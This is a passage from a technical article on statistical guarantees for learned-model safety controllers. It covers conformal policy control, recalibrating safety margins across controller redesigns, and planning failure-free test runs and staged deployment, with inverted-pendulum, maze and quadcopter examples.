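All the corrections so far accept the new controller and change the bound. *Conformal Policy Control* keeps the requirement fixed and limits how far the new controller may depart from a safe one. The engineer needs a safe policy π₀ whose expected loss is at most α, and an optimized policy π₁ whose probabilities can be computed. The loss can be any quantity between 0 and a known maximum B. To control coverage, the engineer can fix r and let the loss be 1 if a run's largest residual exceeds r, and 0 otherwise. Because r stays fixed, it can't trigger the circular dependence.

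The method caps the likelihood ratio between the two policies at a number β:

π^(β)(u | x) ∝ min( π₁(u | x), β π₀(u | x) ).

The sign ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A small β gives the safe policy, and a large β gives the optimized one. The calibration runs determine which values in between are acceptable.

In the pendulum example, let π₀ be the policy that chooses the large torque 5% of the time and π₁ the policy that chooses it half the time. With r fixed at 0.15, every use of the large torque is a miss. For each β, the engineer reweights the 100 calibration runs and adds a hypothetical new run with the largest possible weight and loss. The estimated miss rate is then 6β/(50 + 6β) for β above 0.53, and it reaches 10% at β = 0.93. The resulting policy uses the large torque in 8.5% of runs, so it moves only a small part of the way towards the optimized policy. With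 more calibration runs, this share could approach 10%.

To apply the capped policy, the controller can use rejection sampling, drawing an input from π₁, accepting it with probability min(1, β π₀/π₁), and otherwise drawing again. In the example, it always accepts the small torque but accepts the large one only 9% of the time, and it needs 1.8 draws on average. When β is small, drawing from π₀ and accepting with probability min(1, π₁/(β π₀)) is more efficient. Either way, the controller never has to compute the rescaling factor, which would be hard with many possible inputs.

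The paper treats each round as a single action in a context whose distribution the policy doesn't affect. In a control loop, earlier inputs change later states, and capping the ratio at β for each step would still allow it to reach β^T over a run of T steps. The method fits control better if the action is a choice made once per run, such as a random draw of gains, and the context is the initial state. The plant and the distribution of initial states must also stay the same between calibration and deployment.

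### Assessing a policy and selecting one

Weighted conformal prediction is valid for a policy that the engineer has already chosen. Fannjiang and colleagues also recommend using their intervals to choose between design procedures. *Conformal Policy Control* argues that such a choice voids the coverage guarantee, because the deployed policy then depends on the calibration data in a way that the weights don't account for. The same problem arises when an engineer calibrates a bound for each of ten controllers and deploys the one with the smallest bound.

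The paper's own method makes the selection part of the procedure. It starts with the smallest β, raises it step by step and stops before the first value whose estimated loss exceeds α. It never skips over a failing value to reach a larger one that happens to pass. The theorem then bounds the expected loss of the selected policy by

α + max(α, B − α) · κ,

where κ measures how much, in relative terms, the selected β changes when one calibration sample is replaced by another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and κ = 0.05, the limit is 14.5% instead of 10%. In the pendulum example, replacing one of the 95 small-torque runs with a sixth large-torque run lowers the selected β from 0.93 to 0.79. The extra term can therefore matter when misses are rare and the calibration set is small.

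The theorem also requires exact weights, which take too much computation when several policies produced the data. The implementation instead treats all past policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

In the experiments, the method held the rate of constraint violations at its target of 20% while a program selected training examples from three datasets, one of them on the kinematics of a robot arm. On some datasets, it also produced more accurate models than unrestricted selection. In another test, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated biomolecular design task. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Moderate caps, with α above 0.6, gave slightly better results than no cap because fewer evaluations were wasted. A failure rate of 60% may be acceptable for proposals that are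 easy to test, but not for a physical plant. None of these tests involved a feedback controller.

### Guarantees that hold for most calibration sets

A limit on the expected loss only bounds the average over calibration sets. If the selected policy fails in 5% of runs for nine out of ten calibration sets and in 55% for the tenth, the average failure rate is 10%. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) therefore aim to keep the selected policy's own failure rate below α with probability at least 1 − δ.

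The method estimates the loss of every candidate policy and adds the same safety allowance q to each estimate. A candidate is eligible only if its estimate plus q is at most α. If none qualify, the program uses a known safe policy. The allowance has to cover the largest underestimate among all candidates so that the engineer can pick any eligible one. To find q, the method multiplies each sample's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a standard normal distribution, adds up the results for each candidate and records the largest total. It repeats this many times and sets q to the 1 − δ quantile of the recorded totals.

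Guo and colleagues also replace the sum over all orderings with a faster approximation. They make a table of the probability of each recorded action under each policy, then rescale its rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1. The new policy's row then contains the weights. The approximation can be poor for very small datasets. With one small-torque and one large-torque run from the pendulum example, the exact weight of the large-torque run is 0.95, but the approximation gives 0.81. In their own tests, the researchers found only a small error.

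They tested the full method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection, answering safety questions and filtering medical claims. It met the target with the intended probability and had the lowest risk of the compared methods on the first three tasks. Only the diagnosis and stock tasks had policies that learned from the data they collected. The question-answering test used a fixed sequence of models, and the medical-claims test used a single fixed set of answers.

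The new guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds in the limit of many rounds and gives no bound for a finite number. It is therefore of little use in the early rounds, which matter most when a single bad run can damage the plant. It also requires a fixed, finite set of candidate policies that give every action a positive probability, which again excludes deterministic controllers. Guo and colleagues leave safe exploration in reinforcement learning to future work.

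## Recalibrate with data from each new controller

Data from an old controller can support a residual bound for a new one only if the engineer knows or assumes how their trajectories differ. The engineer can instead run the new controller and measure the model's residuals on those runs. After each deployment, the engineer uses the new data to refit the model or recalibrate the bound, designs the next controller from the result, and repeats the process.

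In the pendulum task with a choice of holding angles, one round of refitting corrects the mistake. The optimizer chose two radians because the crude model understates the torque needed there. When the engineer tries that angle, the rod accelerates at 3.05 rad/s², though the model predicted no acceleration. Adding a θ⁵ term to the model and fitting it to this measurement raises the predicted torque at two radians to 4.51, compared with 4.33 at one. The optimizer now chooses one radian, which is correct. More recordings near upright would hardly have helped, because the new term has almost no effect there. However, the useful measurement came from a deployment in which the controller failed.

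### Earlier versions of the loop

Control engineers have alternated between modelling and design since at least the early 1990s. Schrama (1992) argued in *Accurate Identification for Control* that this is necessary because the model errors that matter depend on the controller, and designing the controller requires a model. Gevers and others developed such schemes over the following years. In 1995, Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers showed that the alternation can settle on a suboptimal controller. A model can correctly predict the current controller's performance and still be wrong about how performance changes with the gains.

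In machine learning, the best-known version of this method is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011 for training policies to imitate an expert. A policy trained only on the expert's runs may make a mistake, reach an unfamiliar state and then make more mistakes. If its error rate on the expert's states is ε, its total loss over T steps can grow as εT². DAgger runs the learned policy, collects the expert's actions for the states it reached, adds them to all earlier data and retrains. If some policy in the class can fit the combined data, at least one of the resulting policies has a low error rate on the states it visits itself. Its total loss then grows only as εT, provided the expert can recover from a mistake with limited additional loss. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, εT² is 100, as bad as failing at every step, while εT is 1.

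Ross and Bagnell (2012) applied the idea to learned dynamics in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In each round they collect half of the new data with a fixed exploration policy and half with the current controller, refit the model to all the data so far, and optimize a new controller. With a fixed dataset, their bound on performance loss contains two mismatch factors. One compares the data with the states and inputs of a good reference controller, and the other with those of the optimized controller. The second factor can be arbitrarily large because the optimization determines which states and inputs the controller visits.

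Including data from each new controller removes the second factor. The exploration data are still necessary, because without them the model could become accurate for a poor controller and never show that a better one exists. The result also requires that some model in the class fits the combined data well. Like DAgger's guarantee, it concerns average performance over the rounds. It doesn't bound the residual along a run, and some of the controllers deployed during those rounds may fail.

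### Why repetition alone falls short

An engineer who needs a residual bound can repeat the calibration instead of refitting the model. Let r_j be the margin in round j and q_j the score that calibration selects from that round's runs. If the engineer uses q_j as the next margin, the bound may not hold, because q_j comes from runs of the controller with margin r_j and the new margin produces a different controller.

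Suppose each unit of margin adds 0.3 units to the scores. Calibrating on runs with a margin of 1 gives a new margin of 1.2. Runs with 1.2 then give 1.26, and runs with 1.26 give 1.278. The margins approach 1.286, but each one is too small for the controller that uses it. If the scores fall as the margin grows, the margins alternate between too small and too large. In the sign-reversal example, the shortfall grows from round to round.

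### A margin that covers its own effect

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore choose the next margin so that it also covers the change in scores it causes. They assume that if two runs start from the same initial state, one with margin r and the other with margin r′, their scores differ by at most κ|r′ − r|, where κ limits how sensitive the scores are to the margin.

Suppose a run under the current controller has a score of at most q_j. The run from the same initial state under the next controller then has a score of at most q_j + κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|. Both controllers draw their initial states from the same distribution, so this larger bound holds for the next controller at least as often as q_j holds for the current one. The next margin is therefore large enough if

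r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|.

For κ below 1, the smallest margin that satisfies this condition is

r_{j+1} = (q_j − κr_j)/(1 − κ) if q_j > r_j,

r_{j+1} = (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ) if q_j ≤ r_j.

With κ = 0.3, r_j = 1 and q_j = 1.2, the first formula gives 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29. Raising the margin from 1 to 1.29 can raise the scores by at most 0.09, and 1.2 + 0.09 = 1.29. Naive repetition approached this value but never reached it. With r_j = 2.75 and q_j = 2.4, the second formula gives 3.225/1.3 ≈ 2.48. The engineer can't lower the margin all the way to 2.4, because the scores might rise by up to 0.08 as the margin falls.

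The proof uses adversarially robust conformal prediction, which Gendler and colleagues developed in 2022 for inputs that an adversary may alter within limits. Here, the change of controller replaces the adversary's alteration. The limit κ applies to every pair of margins at once, so the proof holds even though the calibration scores determined the new margin. The method also needs no likelihood ratios, so it works for deterministic controllers.

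Here q_j is the higher-ranked score that guards against an unlucky calibration set. Its rank is (1 − α)n + √(n ln(1/δ)/2), rounded up, where 1 − δ is the confidence in the calibration set. With n = 200 and α = δ = 0.1, q_j is the 196th smallest score.

That confidence applies to each round separately. To be 95% confident in all 20 rounds together, an engineer could set δ to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, but with α = 0.1 each round would need at least 300 runs.

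### When the margins settle

If κ is 1 or more and the calibrated score exceeds the margin, no larger margin is certain to be enough, because each unit added to the margin may raise the scores by a unit or more. The second formula still works, so the engineer can lower a margin that is too large but can't safely raise one that is too small. In the sign-reversal example, κ is at least 2. For the crude pendulum model, κ can be below 1 only if the runs avoid states where the torque has little effect on V.

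The convergence theorem needs a smaller κ. Let r* be the margin that equals the 1 − α quantile of the scores it produces. If e_j is the distance between r_j and r*, and η_j is the difference between q_j and the true quantile, then

e_{j+1} ≤ (2κ/(1 − κ)) e_j + |η_j|/(1 − κ).

The factor in front of e_j is below 1 exactly when κ is below 1/3. For κ = 0.3 it is 6/7. If |η_j| never exceeds C, the margin eventually stays within about C/(1 − 3κ) of r*. This distance is 2.5C for κ = 0.2 and 10C for κ = 0.3, so the theorem allows large errors even after many rounds when κ is close to 1/3.

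The limit of 1/3 is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the engineer could measure the quantiles exactly. A margin below r* rises to r* or above in one step, because the first formula allows for the largest possible change in the scores. If the margin is above r*, the second formula never takes it below r*, and each step leaves at most 2κ/(1 + κ) of the excess. This fraction is below 1 for every κ below 1, so the margin still converges, though possibly slowly. With κ = 0.8, up to 89% of the excess can remain after each step.

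### Three simulated tests

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compared the repaired update with naive repetition, a single calibration and no margin. They ran two tests, both with 200 calibration runs per round and a coverage target of 90%. The first test used the inverted pendulum with a cubic model, a horizon of 5 seconds, ten rounds and κ = 0.8. In the second, which had 20 rounds and κ = 0.3, a point robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles. The robot's input was its velocity, which the plant rotated by 10 to 32 degrees near each obstacle. The model did not include this rotation. The table gives results from the last round of each test.

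| Method | Pendulum margin | Coverage | Stable runs | Maze margin | Coverage | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0% | 36% | 0 | – | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 0.5271 | 98% | 100% | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Naive repetition | 0.5272 | 99% | 100% | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Repaired update | 0.5282 | 100% | 100% | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

On the pendulum, a single calibration was enough. Calibrating under the first controller, which had a margin of 2, already gave 0.5271. Lowering the margin by almost 1.5 therefore hardly changed the calibrated score, so the true sensitivity was close to zero and a κ of 0.8 only slowed the descent. If the scores don't change with the margin at all, the second formula leaves κ/(1 + κ) = 44% of the excess each round. After nine rounds, about 0.001 of the original 1.47 remains, which matches the small difference between 0.5282 and the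 other margins.

The maze is more informative because the scores did depend on the controller. The repaired margin settled at about 2.38 within roughly two rounds, and its coverage was well above the target, while the margin calibrated only once failed to cover a third of the runs. Counting unsafe runs would not have shown this difference, because all three controllers with a margin were safe in all 500 test runs. That result puts each one's failure probability below about 0.6% at 95% confidence.

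The residual can exceed its bound r without causing an accident. The barrier condition assumes that the model error is as large as r and points straight towards the obstacle, which is rare. A run also counts as a miss if the residual exceeds r at any moment, even when the robot is far from violating the condition. The misses were probably small as well, since a margin only 6% larger covered almost every run. The maze experiment therefore shows that an old bound can lose its coverage and that the repaired update can restore it, but not that the repair prevents accidents.

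The κ term's contribution is also unclear. Once the margin has settled, r_{j+1}, r_j and q_j are equal and the κ term is zero, so the final margin depends only on the rank of the chosen score. With the maze's δ = 0.05, the rule takes the 198th smallest of 200 scores, which covers 98.5% of new runs on average at a settled margin. Naive repetition with the same rank should settle at the same margin, but its coverage was 87.2%, much closer to the 90% expected from the ordinary 181st score. If the naive version used that lower rank, part of the repair's advantage comes from its higher rank. If it used the 198th score, the scores probably changed more with the margin than κ = 0.3 allows.

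In the third test, a simulated quadcopter had to fly through a corridor between columns. A larger margin increased the model's error, because the quadcopter stopped abruptly whenever the safety filter blocked its way, and the model left out damping. With the starting margin of 2, the quadcopter tried to fly around the whole course. A single calibration under that controller reduced the margin to 0.671, and the quadcopter entered the course but got stuck. Repeated recalibration with κ = 0.6 found a margin that let it fly through consistently and keep the required distance. In this case recalibration improved performance, because data from each less cautious controller justified a smaller margin.

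### Where κ comes from

The guarantee depends on κ, which is the product of two constants. The first, L_U, limits how much the controller's input changes per unit of margin. The second, β_T, limits how much a run's score changes per unit of change in the controller over a horizon T:

β_T = L_{ε,u} + (L_{ε,x} + L_{ε,u}L_π) · (L_u/Λ)(e^{ΛT} − 1), with Λ = L_x + L_uL_π.

L_x and L_u bound how fast the plant's dynamics change with the state and the input, L_{ε,x} and L_{ε,u} bound the same rates for the residual, and L_π bounds how fast the controller's input changes with the state. The first term is the direct effect of a different input on the residual. The second term arises because a different input leads to different states, and the deviation between states can grow exponentially.

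These limits must hold throughout a region that contains every run under every margin the engineer might choose. Because the plant is unknown, the engineer must assume the limits or estimate them from samples, as with the Lipschitz constant in Knuth and colleagues' trusted domain. The engineer needs to know how fast the model error and the plant's dynamics can change across this region, but no longer needs to know how large the error is there.

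The exponential also makes β_T far too large for many stable systems. For example, when the controller u = −3x runs the plant ẋ = x + u, deviations shrink at a rate of 2, so changing the controller's output by at most d changes the state by at most d/2, however long the run is. The formula adds the strength of the feedback to the plant's growth rate regardless of the feedback's sign, which gives Λ = 1 + 3 = 4. For T = 5, the resulting bound on the deviation is about 120 million times d.

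On the pendulum, L_x alone is about 14.7. Over 5 seconds, this makes the exponential factor at least e^73.5, or about 10³², so the formula cannot have produced the κ of 0.8 used in that test. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues list the κ for each test without deriving it. They suggest estimating β_T from data, which adds the estimate's own failure probability to δ. The measured coverage is evidence that the update works with the chosen values, but the stated guarantee follows only if those values are upper limits.

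An engineer can partly check κ after each round by comparing the change in the calibrated score with κ times the change in the margin. If the score changed by more, beyond what sampling error explains, κ is too small. In the maze, the single calibration gave a score of 2.246 under a margin of about 2.75, and both later settled at about 2.38. The score rose by 0.13 while the margin fell by 0.37, a sensitivity of about 0.36. This exceeds the κ of 0.3, although sampling error or a difference in rank could explain the excess. Passing the check wouldn't prove κ is large enough, because the next controller may reach states where the scores are more sensitive.

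The two formulas also cover only a change of margin. If the engineer refits the model or changes the gains as well, the condition becomes

r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + β_T · D,

where D is the largest difference between the two controllers' inputs at any state in the region. D depends on r_{j+1}, so the engineer has to solve this numerically, building a controller for each trial margin and comparing it with the current one. After a refit, the engineer also needs to recompute q_j with the new model's residuals, using runs that played no part in the fit. Even without a refit, this version can give a smaller margin than the formulas, because it uses the actual change in the controller and not the worst case L_U.

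### The first deployment

The update makes each new margin large enough for the next controller, but it can't produce the first controller. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues take the first controller's margin as given and don't require it to be safe. In the maze, they obtained it by calibrating the controller without a margin, and that controller was unsafe in 73.8% of runs. Unsafe runs are harmless in a simulation, but a physical robot would have had about 148 of them in 200 calibration runs.

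Unsafe runs can also produce useless data. When the researchers calibrated the quadcopter without a margin, the score was 250.38 because it included the sudden changes in velocity during collisions. With the margin of 2, the score was 0.671. An engineer who started from the unsafe controller would have obtained a margin so large that the quadcopter couldn't do anything. Collisions also violate the assumption that the dynamics change gradually with the state.

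It is safer to start with a controller already known to work in a small region, as in Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, or with a very cautious margin, which the update then lowers. Caution doesn't guarantee small errors, however, as the quadcopter's abrupt stops show. The later rounds carry risk too. Over twenty rounds of 200 runs, a 90% coverage target allows 400 of the 4,000 runs to exceed the margin.

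### When other agents react

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first proposed the update rule in their November 2025 paper on cars and pedestrians. The margin in that paper is the radius around the pedestrian's forecast path. In each round, the car repeats a fixed plan, and the observed forecast errors determine the next radius. The sensitivity κ also includes how strongly pedestrians respond to the car. The paper does assume a safe start, and suggests an initial radius large enough for any plan the car might follow.

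In the simulation, the pedestrian moved away from the car at a speed that fell smoothly with distance, while the forecast didn't account for the car. With 1,000 runs per round, the radius and the plan's objective value settled after a few rounds, and coverage stayed at the required level. But κ was sometimes above 1, so the researchers estimated it in each round by slightly changing the radius and the plan, and treated it as a tuning parameter. This estimate describes the response near the current plan and doesn't bound the response to larger changes. As with the region-wise bounds, no finite κ covers pedestrians who switch abruptly from waiting to crossing. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues added a quadcopter test to the version published in June 2026.

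Also in November 2025, Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, proposed a loop without a guarantee for each round. They move the margin part of the way towards the newly calibrated score:

r_{j+1} = (1 − w)r_j + w·q_j,

with a weight w of 0.8 or 0.9. The two formulas of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues have the same form, but their weight is 1/(1 + κ) when the margin falls and 1/(1 − κ) when it rises. For κ = 0.3 these weights are 0.77 and 1.43, so the margin falls by less than the measured difference and rises by more. With r_j = 1, q_j = 1.2 and w = 0.8, Binny and Dixit's rule gives 1.16, which is too small even for the controller that produced the data.

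Their guarantee therefore applies only once the loop has reached a margin that recalibration leaves unchanged. They prove that the loop converges to such a margin if the product of two sensitivities is less than 1. The first measures how much the calibrated score changes with the distribution of trajectories, and the second measures how much that distribution changes with the margin. Like κ, the second depends on how other agents respond.

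Binny and Dixit tested the method on simulated vehicles that cross each other's paths. Only one vehicle used a margin in the two-vehicle tests, while all three did in the three-vehicle tests. The table shows the test results. A miss means a vehicle was outside its forecast region, and success means the vehicle reached its goal in time without a collision.

| Vehicles and method | Misses allowed | Misses | Collisions | Success |
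|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, calibrated once | 15% | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two, recalibrated | 15% | 12.35% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two, recalibrated and retrained | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three, calibrated once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.33% | 88.5% |
| Three, recalibrated | 10% | 11.03% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, recalibrated and retrained | 10% | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, it missed four times as often as allowed, so engineers can't assume that reactions will shift the errors in a harmless direction. Retraining the forecast in every round gave the highest success rate in both cases. With two vehicles, the collision rates amount to at most three collisions in 200 runs, which is too few to rank the methods by safety.

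The three-vehicle test also shows a weakness in stopping once the margins barely change. Recalibration without retraining met the stopping criterion after four rounds, but when the researchers continued, the margins began to change again. They conclude that this fixed point is unstable. A loop that stops there has no guarantee, because small disturbances move the system away from the point where the guarantee holds.

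Binny and Dixit adapt their framework from performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in 2020 for predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank's forecast of whether a borrower will repay a loan affects the interest rate, and therefore whether the borrower repays. In that theory, a model is stable if no other model does better on the data that its use produces. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if changing the model changes the data little enough. A different model may still do better on the data that its own use would produce.

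The same can happen with margins if the sensitivity exceeds 1. Suppose the calibrated score is 0.5 for margins up to 1, then rises steeply to 2 for margins above 1.5, because a cautious robot keeps stopping abruptly. Recalibrating with a margin of 0.5 then gives 0.5 again, and recalibrating with a margin of 2 gives 2. An engineer who starts at 2 will stay there, although the robot would work with a margin of 0.5. None of the recorded runs use a smaller margin, so the engineer would have to test one deliberately, much as Ross and Bagnell keep collecting exploration data alongside the current controller's runs.

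## Test the frozen controller on fresh trajectories

Recalibration produces a controller and a margin r, but the claim that the margin is large enough depends on an assumed sensitivity κ. The engineer can check the result without κ by freezing the learned model, the margin and everything else that affects the input, then testing the controller from new starting states. These states are drawn at random from the distribution that the controller will face in use.

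Redesigning the controller after calibration broke exchangeability. Once the controller is frozen, the new runs can't influence it. The outcome of each run depends only on its own starting state and disturbances, so if these are independent draws from one distribution, the outcomes are too. The claim no longer has to rest on the old calibration data. The margin r may be a poor choice, but it is now fixed, so we can check whether each new run stays within it.

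Recent papers on learned controllers follow this order. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) takes a threshold from one set of runs and uses an independent set to estimate how often the controller exceeds it. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) freezes both the policy and the solver settings before drawing the starting states for the test. It also gives any run that ends early the worst possible result, because discarding aborted runs would remove failures from the data.

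A controller that learns during a run can still count as frozen if it returns to the same stored state before each run.

### What to measure in each run

Each test run answers two questions: whether the residual stayed within r, and whether the plant stayed safe.

By the barrier argument, a run that starts safe stays safe if the controller always satisfies the condition with margin r and the residual never exceeds r. So if a run from a safe state becomes unsafe, either the residual exceeded r or the controller failed to satisfy the condition, for example because no admissible input existed and a fallback took over. This gives

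P(unsafe) ≤ P(residual exceeds r) + P(condition not satisfied).

If the controller always satisfies the condition and the residual exceeds r in at most 5% of runs, at most 5% of runs are unsafe.

The reverse doesn't hold, because an error larger than r does no harm if it points away from the boundary of the safe set. In the maze simulation, every run stayed safe, even though the error exceeded the margin in a third of them. A controller that passes the safety test but fails the residual test is safe for reasons the proof doesn't cover, so the engineer has less reason to expect the same result on another task.

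If a run becomes unsafe even though the measured residual stayed within r and the controller satisfied the condition, something is wrong with the setup. The measurements may have missed a peak in the residual, or the controller may have checked the condition only when it updated the input, whereas the proof assumes the condition holds at every moment. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also give a discrete-time condition, h(f̂(x,u)) − L_h r ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), where r bounds the error in the predicted next state and L_h limits how fast h changes with the state. This condition guarantees safety only at the update times.

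### How many runs to plan

If a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, all n test runs succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, this drops below 5% at n = 299. An engineer who sees no failure in 299 independent runs can therefore claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For confidence 1 − δ, a test without failures needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) derives this requirement for controllers and plants of any complexity, so testing a pendulum takes as many trajectories as testing a humanoid robot.

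If some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the upper limit on the failure rate, which is the highest rate at which that many failures or fewer would have a probability of at least δ. One failure in 299 runs gives a limit of 1.6%. *CORE-RL* (2026) warns against the more common normal approximation, which is unreliable for failure rates near zero. After 20 runs without a failure, that approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if failure were impossible, while the Clopper–Pearson limit is 13.9%.

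Passing any one of the tests in the table supports a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. A test that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but it often rejects good controllers.

| Failures allowed | Runs | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

The engineer has to choose the row in advance. Someone who plans 299 runs, sees one failure and continues to 473 gives the controller two chances to pass, which raises the probability that a controller with a 1% failure rate passes from 5% to 7.6%. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues therefore advise writing down the number of runs and the rule for drawing starting states before the first run (*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, 2024). For engineers who want to stop early, they recommend confidence sequences,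 which stay valid whenever the test ends.

The residual test works the same way, usually with a less strict target. To support 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the engineer needs 29 runs without a miss, or 200 runs with at most 12 misses. The same runs can serve both tests. If the engineer accepts only controllers that pass both, a controller that violates either limit has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

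The 95% describes the test, not the probability that a controller that passes meets the limit. Suppose engineers test 100 controllers with 299 runs each. Ten of the controllers have a failure rate of 0.1%, and the other 90 have a failure rate just over 1%. About seven of the first group and four or five of the second pass, so more than a third of the controllers that pass don't meet the limit.

### Redesigns and reused test runs

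When a controller fails the test, the engineer will probably change it and test again. Each new version is another chance for a bad controller to pass. The engineer can allow for this by deciding in advance how many versions to test and dividing the 5% error budget among them. With up to five versions, each gets 1% and needs 459 new runs without a failure (ln 0.01 / ln 0.99, rounded up).

The engineer needs a similar correction when testing several controllers and keeping the best, because of the optimizer's curse. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager showed this with a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They computed an upper bound on the cost of each of 20 plans from 30 runs and chose the plan with the lowest bound. The bounds were meant to hold 80% of the time, but the chosen plan's bound met that target only with the correction. It often takes less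 work to choose a controller first and then test only that one on new runs.

Reusing the old test runs after retuning is a more serious problem because it can hide the failures that remain. Suppose a controller fails from 100 small groups of starting states, and each run has a 0.02% chance of starting in any given group, so the failure rate is 2%. A test of 299 runs finds about six of these groups. The engineer fixes the controller for those six and repeats the test from the same 299 starting states. Every run now succeeds, which seems to support a failure rate below 1%, but the real rate is still about 1.9%. With 299 new starting states, the controller would have only about a 0.3% chance of succeeding in every run.

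Dividing the error budget does not solve this. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) explains that the calculation fails if the next version depends on results from the same test set. A new test set for each version restores the guarantee but takes many samples. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers an algorithm for reusing one test set many times without overfitting to it. Such methods limit how much the analyst learns from each use, for example by adding noise to the answers. This would be a serious drawback in control, because engineers most want to study the failed runs.

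Reusing test sets has done little harm in some fields. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that when researchers made new versions of two popular image-recognition test sets, accuracy generally dropped, but the models that had done better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. That is reassuring for people who compare models, but a safety claim depends on the absolute failure rate, which is usually estimated from hundreds of runs rather than thousands of images.

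### What a proof adds to direct tests

An engineer who can test safety directly may not need to prove anything about the residual, depending on the resources each test requires and how rare the failures are.

If runs are easy to do and harmless, counting unsafe runs gives better evidence than checking residuals. When the controller always satisfies the barrier condition, the residual exceeds r in every unsafe run, so a limit computed from residuals is never lower than one computed from unsafe runs. The barrier condition is still useful for constructing the controller, and the residuals help explain a failure.

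Runs that are easy to collect usually come from a simulator, which has errors of its own. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager allow for them by assuming that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most some amount, and adding that amount to the limit. If the amount is 0.5%, claiming that the plant's failure rate is below 1% requires showing that the simulated rate is below 0.5%, which takes 598 runs without a failure. If the amount is 1% or more, simulation can't support the claim.

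Where a failure can injure someone or destroy the plant, the engineer needs a reason to expect safety before the first run, because even a controller that fails in only 5% of runs has a 64% chance of failing at least once in the first 20. A barrier proof with a cautious margin can provide that reason if independent evidence supports its residual bound. Measuring residuals can also reveal a problem before it causes an accident. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) similarly argues that if near misses are much more common than accidents, developers who investigate them can gain confidence faster than losses occur. The paper also argues that developers must expect a car to be safe enough before they deploy it, even in a pilot.

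Direct testing takes too many runs when failures are very rare. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million requires about three million runs without a failure. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they have a lower fatality rate than human drivers. At the time, Waymo claimed to have driven 20 million miles.

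A proof can help with rare failures only if its residual bound doesn't come from the same kind of sampling. To bound the residual in all but one in a million runs, split conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 calibration runs. A regional bound based on physics avoids this requirement, but the claim is only as reliable as the physical assumptions. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests using conventional methods to verify a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, and combining this evidence with the results of road tests.

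### Deploy in stages

Staged deployment limits the damage while evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues for self-driving cars. The scheme uses prior evidence and the record so far to compute a cautious lower bound on the probability of operating without failure for a limited future period. The deployment policy depends on this bound, which rises with safe operation.

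For the pendulum, an engineer might first test one-second runs that start within 0.1 radians of upright, then five-second runs from the same range, and finally five-second runs from within half a radian. If all 299 runs at a stage succeed, they support a failure rate below 1% for that starting distribution and duration. A five-second run also tests the one-second run it begins with, but one-second runs don't support a claim about five-second ones. A five-second run doesn't count as five one-second tests, because after the first second the pendulum may be in a state outside the starting distribution.

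Results from a narrow range of starting states can count towards a test on a wider range if the controller stays the same. Suppose 90% of starting states in the wider test fall in the narrow range. If 368 runs sampled from the narrow range all succeed, the failure rate there is below 1% with 97.5% confidence. If 72 runs sampled from the other 10% also all succeed, the failure rate there is below 5% with the same confidence. The overall failure rate is then at most 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%, with 95% confidence.

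When an operator presses an emergency stop, nobody learns what the controller would have done. The engineer should count the run as a failure unless the deployed system will have the same stop mechanism. If a stage fails and the engineer changes the controller, the new version must restart at the first stage.

Moving the same system to a new environment also weakens the evidence from the old one. In a self-driving car example, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates that 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old environment provide as much evidence as about 120 in the new one. This figure depends on a prior belief about how the two environments compare, which the paper supports by noting that adverse scenarios are less common in the new one.

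### How to word the guarantee

The claim should specify the test environment, because small changes can have large effects. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues tested a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 38 of 50 runs in one new setting, but in only 4 of 50 when another red object was in view. The claim should also specify the hardware. If one motor in 20 is faulty, 299 successful runs with a single good motor don't show how the controller performs with a faulty one.

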